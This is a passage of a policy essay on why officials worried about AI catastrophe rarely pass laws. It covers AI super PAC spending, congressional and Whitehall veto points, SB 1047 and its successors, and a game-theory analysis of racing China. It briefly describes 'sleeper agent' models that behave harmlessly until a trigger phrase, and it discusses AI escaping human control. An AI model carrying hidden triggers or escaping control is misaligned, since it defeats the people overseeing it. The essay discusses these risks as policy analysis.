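| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
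| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

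Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But its side backed a losing Republican in Alabama, and most of the Republicans whom either camp supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Democrats won control of Congress, so donors who backed Republicans in close races were likely to see their candidates lose. Donors with no particular interest in AI policy did badly too. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, lists the defeats of Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and of two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

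The headline totals can also mislead. White found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, and that $74.7 million was spent on the losing campaigns. Most of that was crypto money, including more than $64 million in one Ohio race.

The midterms therefore show that a candidate could win when a well-funded AI network opposed her, but not that voters punished candidates for taking AI money or rewarded anyone for worrying about extinction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

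### How far does money deter officials?

A super PAC that legislators fear can influence them without winning many races. Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which rewards allies and punishes opponents to deter others. In 2024 Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, and Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

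Brown ran again in 2026 and won, despite the $64 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, explains how Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White, a longstanding critic of the crypto industry, argues that much of the PACs' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that Brown's win has weakened it. Legislators who looked only at the overall success rate would have overestimated the danger the PACs posed.

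Leading the Future can't afford to attack everyone. At $8.1 million a target, the $140 million it says it has raised would pay for about 17 campaigns like the one against Bores, and there are 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators. If only 20 of them pushed for strict AI laws, each would be at serious risk of attack, but if 500 did, most would not be targeted. Each official's risk falls as others join in, as it does with ridicule, so the threat of campaign spending gives worried officials another reason to wait for each other.

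The threat may not be strong enough to keep people quiet. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI in September 2026, when Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend and the election was weeks away. Taking the group's support can also hurt a candidate. In the spring, advocacy groups wrote to several Democrats urging them to refuse it, and by the autumn a candidate had to consider whether voters would hold the money against her.

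But deterrence works mostly by keeping people from acting. A state legislator might ask her staff to draft an AI testing bill in July 2026, then decide to work on school buses instead after her campaign manager shows her what Leading the Future spent against Bores. With no bill introduced, no super PAC would attack her, and no campaign filing would record her decision. A study of the races in which AI money was spent would leave her out and include mainly the candidates who were willing to take the risk.

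Researchers could look for people like her. State legislatures' drafting offices know which bills members requested and then dropped, and some might share the numbers without the names. If fear of super PACs matters, requests for AI bills should have fallen after August 2025 among members who faced a competitive primary, compared with members who didn't. Researchers could also test for a change after June 2026, when legislators learned from Bores's campaign that the industry would spend millions against one of them and might regret it.

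## How do institutions stop a willing official?

A legislator who will risk her reputation and her seat over AI still can't pass a law by herself. Somebody has to draft the bill, and then a series of other people have to agree to it. Any of them may refuse for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

### Staff and expertise

British legislators have few staff. According to ControlAI, MPs have three to five, who are often busy with constituents' problems such as a delayed visa or a mouldy flat, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have only two to four. An MP who wants to act after a briefing may have to rely on one researcher who also writes her speeches.

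American offices are larger. A member of the US House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and a senator's office often has more than 30 people. House members represent about seven times as many people as MPs, so much of the extra staff time goes on casework. But reading a bill takes the same time however many constituents a member has, so a bigger office can more easily spare someone to do it. Congressional committees also have their own specialist staff, who do much of the serious drafting.

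Legislators can call on outside researchers too. Congress has the Congressional Research Service, with about 600 staff, and the Government Accountability Office, which has a technology team. Congress stopped funding its dedicated Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. MPs have the House of Commons Library, whose briefings include *AI safety* by Rough (2026), a short introduction that covers topics from biased medical software to superintelligence. That briefing would help an MP who is new to the subject, but she needs someone who has tested a dangerous model to tell her whether a particular testing requirement would catch one.

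Few technical AI experts work for legislatures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over a hundred, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a 2026 speech by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. But they report to the government. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

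Many of the others work for AI companies. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, compares this with the financial crisis of 2008, when the people who understood derivatives worked almost entirely for the firms that were collapsing. He also asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one, Allison Gardner, who has a PhD in computational biology. (A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, and an MP can ask good questions without a doctorate if somebody competent helps her to prepare.)

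Companies readily explain AI to legislators who lack their own experts. Several British parliamentarians and staffers told ControlAI that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. The imbalance between industry and other groups is easiest to measure in Brussels, because senior European Commission officials have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 such meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

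Those figures measure access, not influence. Many more companies than campaign groups have a direct stake in AI rules, and the EU agreed its AI Act that December despite the lopsided meetings. But an official who hears from industry 84 times and from academics once will know the objections to a rule much better than the reasons for it.

### How a bill dies in Congress

Suppose a member of the House introduces a bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models for loss of control before release. The Speaker refers it to the committees that cover its subject, and AI falls under several. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, Science oversees the standards agency that houses the government's AI testers, and Judiciary would want to review any criminal penalties. A chair whose committee is not given part of the bill to review has a reason to oppose it even if she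 likes it. Most bills fail in committee, usually because the chair never schedules a vote.

If the committees approve the bill, House leaders decide whether the full House votes on it. The Senate has its own committees, and its majority leader can also keep the bill from a vote. Most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block one. If both chambers pass the bill, the president can veto it.

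| Who can stop the bill | How supporters can get around them |
|---|---|
| House committee chair | A petition signed by 218 members, some of whom must usually defy their own leaders |
| House leaders | The same petition |
| Senate committee chair | Attach the text to another bill |
| Senate majority leader | Attach the text to another bill |
| 41 senators | Put it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority but must be about money |
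| President | Two-thirds of both chambers |

If each of these six had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the bill would have only a 26% chance of becoming law. Their decisions aren't really independent, because members of one party tend to agree, so a bill that party leaders want will often clear several stages together. A bill that only a few worried members want won't have this advantage.

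In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that a federal agency license advanced AI models. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators from both parties proposed federal oversight of the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Congress fast-tracked neither proposal, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had spent months on AI briefings and controlled the Senate's schedule. But in his May 2024 road map he told the committees to write AI laws through their normal process, which sent the subject back to the first stage of lawmaking. Romney didn't expect his proposal to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses", and he retired the following January.

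Legislators can avoid some of these obstacles by adding a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. In 2024, Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs used the annual defence bill to propose that a human must take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The tactic works best for small provisions, since a larger one would give members a reason to oppose the defence bill.

### How a bill dies in Whitehall

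A British government with a comfortable majority in the Commons can pass almost any bill it introduces. The Lords can delay it, but by convention they don't block anything the governing party promised in its manifesto. Most of the opportunities to stop a bill therefore come before it is introduced.

A minister who wants a new law normally writes to cabinet colleagues for their agreement, and any department can object. A cabinet committee then decides which bills get time in Parliament. The government announces the chosen bills in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the start of each session. The speech of May 2026 set out 35 bills, according to DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026). A minister whose bill isn't among them will usually have to wait for the next session, and may have moved to a different job by then.

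Members outside the government can introduce bills, but they get very little time to debate them. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got an AI regulation bill through the Lords in May 2024. It died that month when Rishi Sunak called an election.

All this makes a British minister's failure harder to see than an American legislator's. A stalled bill in Congress has a number, a text and a list of sponsors. A minister's stalled proposal may leave only a letter to colleagues, which the public rarely gets to read.

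### Why agreement on the problem isn't enough

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up some ideas after ignoring them for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, mostly about health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials notice problems, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes long before anybody asks for them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood.

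A measure can pass when officials recognize a problem, a workable proposal exists, the politics are favorable, and somebody is ready to push it through. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. It closes when the public loses interest or a sympathetic minister leaves, so officials who start drafting only once it opens will probably be too late.

Officials who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. One senator who fears superintelligence may want a licensing agency, another may want a treaty, and a third may want America to build superintelligence first. All three could sign the same statement about the danger and then vote against each other's bills.

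Kingdon's account explains old laws better than it predicts new ones, because after a law has passed, somebody can always find a problem, a proposal and a political mood that came together. It is still useful for working out what was missing when a bill failed.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then known to the public had used. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. They also couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. (Some of the people most worried about extinction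 thought even this was too timid.)

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Over the summer OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August an Assembly committee weakened it, with Wiener's agreement. The new version no longer created a state agency to oversee the models or let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm had happened. Anthropic had asked for changes like these, and afterwards judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16.

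Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Legislators hadn't overridden any governor for more than four decades.

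So one man stopped a bill that large majorities supported, while saying he shared its author's concern. His stated reason isn't very convincing, because a year later he signed a law that also puts its main duties on only the biggest developers. Lobbying may have mattered more, though companies lobbied him in 2025 as well. The simplest explanation for the two decisions is that the later law demanded much less of the companies.

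### Britain's promised AI law

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a huge majority, but its first King's Speech that July promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording more tentative.

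Observers first expected the UK's AI bill in March 2025, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025), but the government delayed it until at least the next King's Speech. By then ministers were planning a broader bill that also covered AI companies' use of copyrighted material. That probably made agreement harder, because it brought musicians, publishers and film studios into an argument about a handful of AI developers.

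Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had warned publicly about losing control of AI, and he had a manifesto pledge, a department and a Commons majority behind him. But he left the job in September 2025 without publishing an AI bill. That summer the science minister, Lord Vallance, had said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* describes mounting criticism of Labour over the pledge as Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, took over.

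None of the 35 bills in the May 2026 King's Speech was an AI bill. The government chose how to use its parliamentary time, so a lack of time can't fully explain the omission.

In July Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished the technology department. The business department took over frontier AI (the most advanced systems), a unit in the prime minister's office took over AISI, and the culture department got the government's AI incubator (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Burnham also let Narayan, the AI minister, attend cabinet, but Ball found it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, thought the reorganisation would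 take 12 months, "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

Narayan doesn't seem to think the danger is nonsense. Transformer's profile *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* describes him as careful not to dismiss catastrophic risks. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked him about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in the *Times*. The denial covers only one week, but a letter to colleagues is how a minister would normally start seeking agreement to a bill.

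At Labour's conference shortly afterwards, Narayan said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The lawyer John Buyers told Breese that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A ban on training in Britain also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence in California.

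On 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that was already close to passing. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. It would cover developers whose models are used by critical services, such as energy companies. Smith objects that Parliament had about one day to examine it. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry were to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

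This is close to what Kingdon would predict. AI agents had broken into government systems that summer, so ministers had a problem to cite, and the cyber bill meant they did not have to wait for a place in the next King's Speech. But the bill they happened to have was about cyberattacks, so the new powers were too.

In November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law. According to its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the government lacks adequate power to access a model, demand evidence of its safety before release or stop its deployment. The committee includes Conservatives and Liberal Democrats and has a Labour majority, but it can't introduce government legislation. Earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body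 coordinates AI regulation.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was in danger of outpacing human control. His main response was to seek an international agreement at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. The government would pursue this agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

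On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest reason for not legislating. He rejected a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release because Britain might lose access to them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its valuable early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*.

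Some evidence supports his fear, but it is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. The EU has the AI Act as well as strict privacy and competition rules, which together can explain only part of its 11%. Companies might react more strongly to a tougher British law, but these figures are not evidence that they abandon a large market once it regulates them.

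Successive ministers postponed the British bill, and each delay gave the next minister a new reason to wait. No single decision seems to have ended it. If Reynolds is right about access, companies and a government in another country hold the most effective veto over the bill.

### The attempt to bar state laws

In May 2025 the US House passed President Trump's budget bill, which contained a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. The ban's supporters had put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, without Democratic votes. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the provision was obscure enough that opposition grew only after the House vote.

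Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. She said later that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no. Her staff could have found the ban by searching the text for "artificial intelligence", so a shortage of staff is only part of the explanation. Members routinely vote on bills of a thousand pages that nobody in their office has read in full.

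In the Senate, Republicans had enough votes to pass the ban without Democrats, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it. Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

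The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to delete the ban, because by then its supporters knew they had lost. Few of its opponents were mainly worried about a catastrophe. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to protect a child-safety law her state had just passed. The legislature there meets only every other year, so she would have had to wait two years to respond. The governors were defending their states' powers.

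Veto points favour whoever wants to keep the law as it is. The Senate stalled Romney's proposal, but it also protected the states that wanted to act, because nobody could stop them without its members' agreement.

Supporters of the ban tried to put a version of it into the defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. Even if that bill never passes, a governor might drop an AI bill to avoid a lawsuit or keep the broadband money.

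### What did pass, and why there

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow their recommendations, and later dropped a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

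That June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Their version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governors of New York often negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it, and Kathy Hochul did so here. The version she agreed to in December was much closer to SB 53, with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million.

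| What developers must do | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents within | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

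Both laws require companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk, but neither lets the state block a model's release because the model is too dangerous.

California and New York have moved faster than Congress because Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in each state, and neither state's senate has a 60-vote rule like the U.S. Senate's. But these conditions already existed in California when Newsom vetoed the first bill in 2024, so they don't explain why he signed a later one. The later bill's weaker contents and the advice of experts he had chosen himself seem more important. That advice also let him change course without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

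California also had less to fear than Britain from the companies it was regulating, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that developers would leave the state, but Newsom, unlike Reynolds, didn't have to worry that a law would cut his voters off from the companies' models.

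## When is not acting a reasoned choice?

Jonathan Reynolds may have been right. If companies really would withhold their newest models from a country that insisted on testing them, a British minister who fears a catastrophe might sensibly decide not to require the tests by law.

An official who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to support a particular measure only if she also believes that it would lower the risk and be worth its drawbacks. She could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still vote against a bill that she thinks would leave it at 10%. Officials in the United States most readily cite China as their reason for not acting.

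### Vance's answer on a pause

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted by Nate Soares of MIRI. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* treats the remark as typical of Washington, where people constantly talk of a superpower showdown with an outright winner.

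To turn Vance's worry into an argument against pausing, one has to accept four claims:

- AI might really get out of control.
- China would carry on if the United States paused.
- China would then take the lead and keep it.
- Life under Chinese AI would be so bad that avoiding it justifies a higher risk of losing control.

Vance didn't dispute that AI might get out of control. He left open how China would respond, and his own government could try to find out by asking Beijing and working out how each country could check on the other. Whether China would take the lead depends on the length of the pause, since a country that is a year ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead.

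The comparison between Chinese domination and losing control of AI is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Somebody who believes a runaway AI would kill everyone can't think Chinese rule would be worse, since people living under it would at least be alive. But she might accept a small chance of extinction to avoid a near certainty of Chinese rule, so the argument depends on how likely each outcome is.

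Some of Soares's friends thought Vance's answer showed that he was set on a suicidal race. Soares found it encouraging, because Vance was engaging with the real problem rather than treating AI as just another industry that regulators wanted to stifle. Vance said he didn't know, so both readings are possible.

### A hearing about two fears

A month later, members of Congress raised concerns about both China and loss of control at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of that hearing, held on 25 June. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by saying that America was in "a new Cold War". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a film clip that he introduced as the last humans in *The Matrix* fighting a rogue AI army. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but also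 said nobody should release American or Chinese AI "until we know it is safe".

Krishnamoorthi was drafting a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a caustic commentary on the hearing, supports the aim but points out that nobody knows how to ensure such alignment.

Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance as urgently as it had pursued the atomic bomb, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. Transformer reported that Rep. Jill Tokuda instead asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out before a witness could answer properly.

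Mark Beall, the witness from the AI Policy Network, tried to reconcile the two fears by describing two races. One is the contest with China for money and military power, which he wanted America to win. The other is the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and said America should consider narrow talks with China about safeguards if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. An official could support all of this and still oppose a pause.

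Rep. Dusty Johnson said safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he had seen no tradeoff so far, because customers prefer safer products, just as they prefer cars with airbags. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and said he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

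Clark is probably right about features that customers want, such as a model that doesn't leak their data. He is less convincing about tests that delay a release. Earlier in the hearing, he said that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour, in which the model seems harmless until a particular phrase sets it off. A country with a year's lead could easily absorb that delay, but a country with a five-week lead would lose most of its lead.

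Rep. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for the most extreme uses of AI, but thought America had to win first because it is hard "to regulate from behind". Winning first can work if the winner can control what it has built, but otherwise there may be no one left to negotiate an agreement with.

### Two countries and a pause

Simple arithmetic helps show when fear of a rival justifies racing. Suppose two countries can each either race to build superintelligence or pause. For each country, winning the race alone is worth 10, a shared pause 6, an even race 5, and losing 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If either country races, the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

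| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10 |
| We race | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 |

A country does better to pause if its rival pauses (6 versus −1) and to race if its rival races (−5.5 versus −10). Both countries would much prefer pausing together to racing together, but neither wants to pause alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will pause if it is sure enough that the other will.

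In this example, "sure enough" means putting the chance that the rival pauses at about 39%. If that chance is *r*, pausing is worth 16*r* − 10 to us on average and racing is worth 4.5*r* − 5.5. The two are equal when *r* is 4.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 0.39. So an official who thinks China will probably race might still favour a pause, but one who puts the chance of a Chinese pause at 20% should not.

So far, we have assumed that our joining the race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. It might, because rivals in a close race have less time for testing and because two projects could go wrong instead of one. Call the risk when both countries race *p*. Racing is then worth 5 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*, while pausing alone is still worth −10. The two are equal when *p* is 15 ÷ 105, or about 14.3%. If joining the race raises the risk from 10% to more than about 14.3%, we should pause even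 though the rival won't.

| Change to the original example | What we should do |
|---|---|
| The risk is 2% if anyone races | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Losing is worth −50 | Pause alone only if joining raises the risk above about 57% |
| Winning is worth 6 and losing is worth 4 | Pause alone if joining raises the risk above about 10.9% |
| Catastrophe is worth −1,000 | Pause alone if joining raises the risk above about 10.4% |

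If the risk of catastrophe is 10% whether or not the United States races, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between racing and pausing alone, because the expected loss from it is the same either way. An official who thinks China will run the risk anyway can therefore be terrified of extinction and still support an American race. Changing her mind would require persuading her that American racing adds to the danger or that China might stop.

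### Does the example fit the real rivalry?

Someone who shares Vance's fear of enslavement thinks losing would be worth far less than 0, and this assumption favours racing more than any other. That assumption depends on the winner keeping its lead. In PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, describes a scenario in which an AI that improves itself gives the first country a lead the other can't close. He presents it as one possible world, though he says the heads of major American AI companies are among those who think we live in it. If the loser could catch up within a year or two, winning and losing would be worth much the same, and a small increase in risk would make racing a mistake.

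Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the United States and China have such different goals for AI that it is hard to call their competition a race. Mahnken described China to the committee as a "fast follower" that improves on other people's inventions. *Congress Asks Better Questions* concludes from this that if America speeds up every time a follower gets close, the follower will speed up too. An American slowdown would then slow China as well, at least until China had nothing left to copy.

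Clark offered a better argument for racing. He told the committee that America can manage the risk of misbehaving AI at home but "can't manage this in China". If he is right that American developers are more careful, an American lead might lower the risk of catastrophe. But developers take less care when they have to hurry, and Clark works for one of the companies hoping to lead.

Other companies have profited from the rivalry more directly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China and won lucrative defence contracts. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but China could still be a serious rival.

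China has also been willing to talk. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). AI topped the leaders' agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

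Neither government promised to slow down, and trust between them seems low. That month, Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times said that American calls to slow AI and American refusals to do so were both meant to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Beijing won't join a pause that it thinks is a trick to protect America's lead. An official can reasonably conclude that the chance of a Chinese pause is well below 39% today. That would give her a reason not to pause alone, but also a reason to try to raise that chance.

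### Bad rules are hard to remove

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, worries that early regulation will make poor rules hard to remove. Legislators have to write rules for the technology they can see, and by the time those rules are widely known to be wrong, many people want to keep them. Companies have hired people to comply with them, an agency has formed to administer them, and large firms may have come to like them because small competitors can't afford the paperwork.

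SB 1047, which used a threshold for training computation, is an example of the problem. In September 2024, while the bill was on Gavin Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by using more computation to answer each question. This made training computation a worse guide to what a model could do. The bill partly allowed for such changes by letting a state agency update the threshold, but only from 2027, more than two years after o1's release.

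Supporters of early rules often suggest an expiry date so that legislators must review the law, but this helps less than one might hope. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent.

The Patriot Act also shows a danger of waiting, which is that legislators who have no law ready when disaster strikes will write one quickly, while they are frightened. Beall and Clark both gave the House committee a version of this argument. Beall said that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear power may have led to an accident, and then to so much regulation that America lost access to nuclear energy. His history is doubtful, because the federal government had licensed reactors since the 1950s, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident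 in 1979. His general point is sound, though, and Britain's amendment to its cybersecurity bill, which Parliament had about a day to examine, is a more recent case. Officials must often choose between acting early with a rule that is probably flawed and acting late with one that has different flaws.

Ball supports some rules. In October 2024 he wrote an article in *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks an AI catastrophe is far more likely than Ball does. They proposed that AI companies should disclose the dangerous capabilities of models in development and publish their safety arguments, and that the law should protect whistleblowers. A disclosure rule is easier to correct than a licensing system. If legislators ask for the wrong information, they waste some time, but they don't stop anyone from building something useful.

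Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, objects to raising the alarm without a proposal. Replying to Soares's call for more courage, he wrote that a coalition to "stop" AI could make matters much worse in many possible futures, so he couldn't honestly demand a stop without saying what he wanted the coalition to do. He compared such a demand to that of the Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to end. They were right in a sense, but what mattered was how it ended, and many of them did very badly under its successor.

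A frightened public might similarly support a law that moves all advanced AI development into secret military projects, where outsiders couldn't examine it. Another commenter on the essay, in the MIRI author's original thread, said that sensible politicians care less about a bill's aim than about its first- and second-order effects, because they have seen many bills do things their sponsors never mentioned.

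Somebody in the same discussion replied to Ngo that people with his view often end up telling outsiders that stopping would be naive and that carrying on with some safeguards is best, without adding that they would stop if they knew how to do it well. Ngo accepted this and said he was trying to say more often that he wished people just wouldn't build such systems. An official could similarly say in public that the risk is real but that she hasn't yet seen a bill she supports. Her colleagues would then know that she shares their worry, and she wouldn't have committed herself to a bad law.

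Timid proposals can backfire too. Soares suspects that SB 1047 did some harm because its authors played down extinction. He thinks Vance and Senator Ted Cruz saw such proposals as an attempt to regulate an ordinary new industry, and became more opposed to them. A critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and even less likely to pass. Neither can prove their view, because nobody knows how a bolder bill would have fared.

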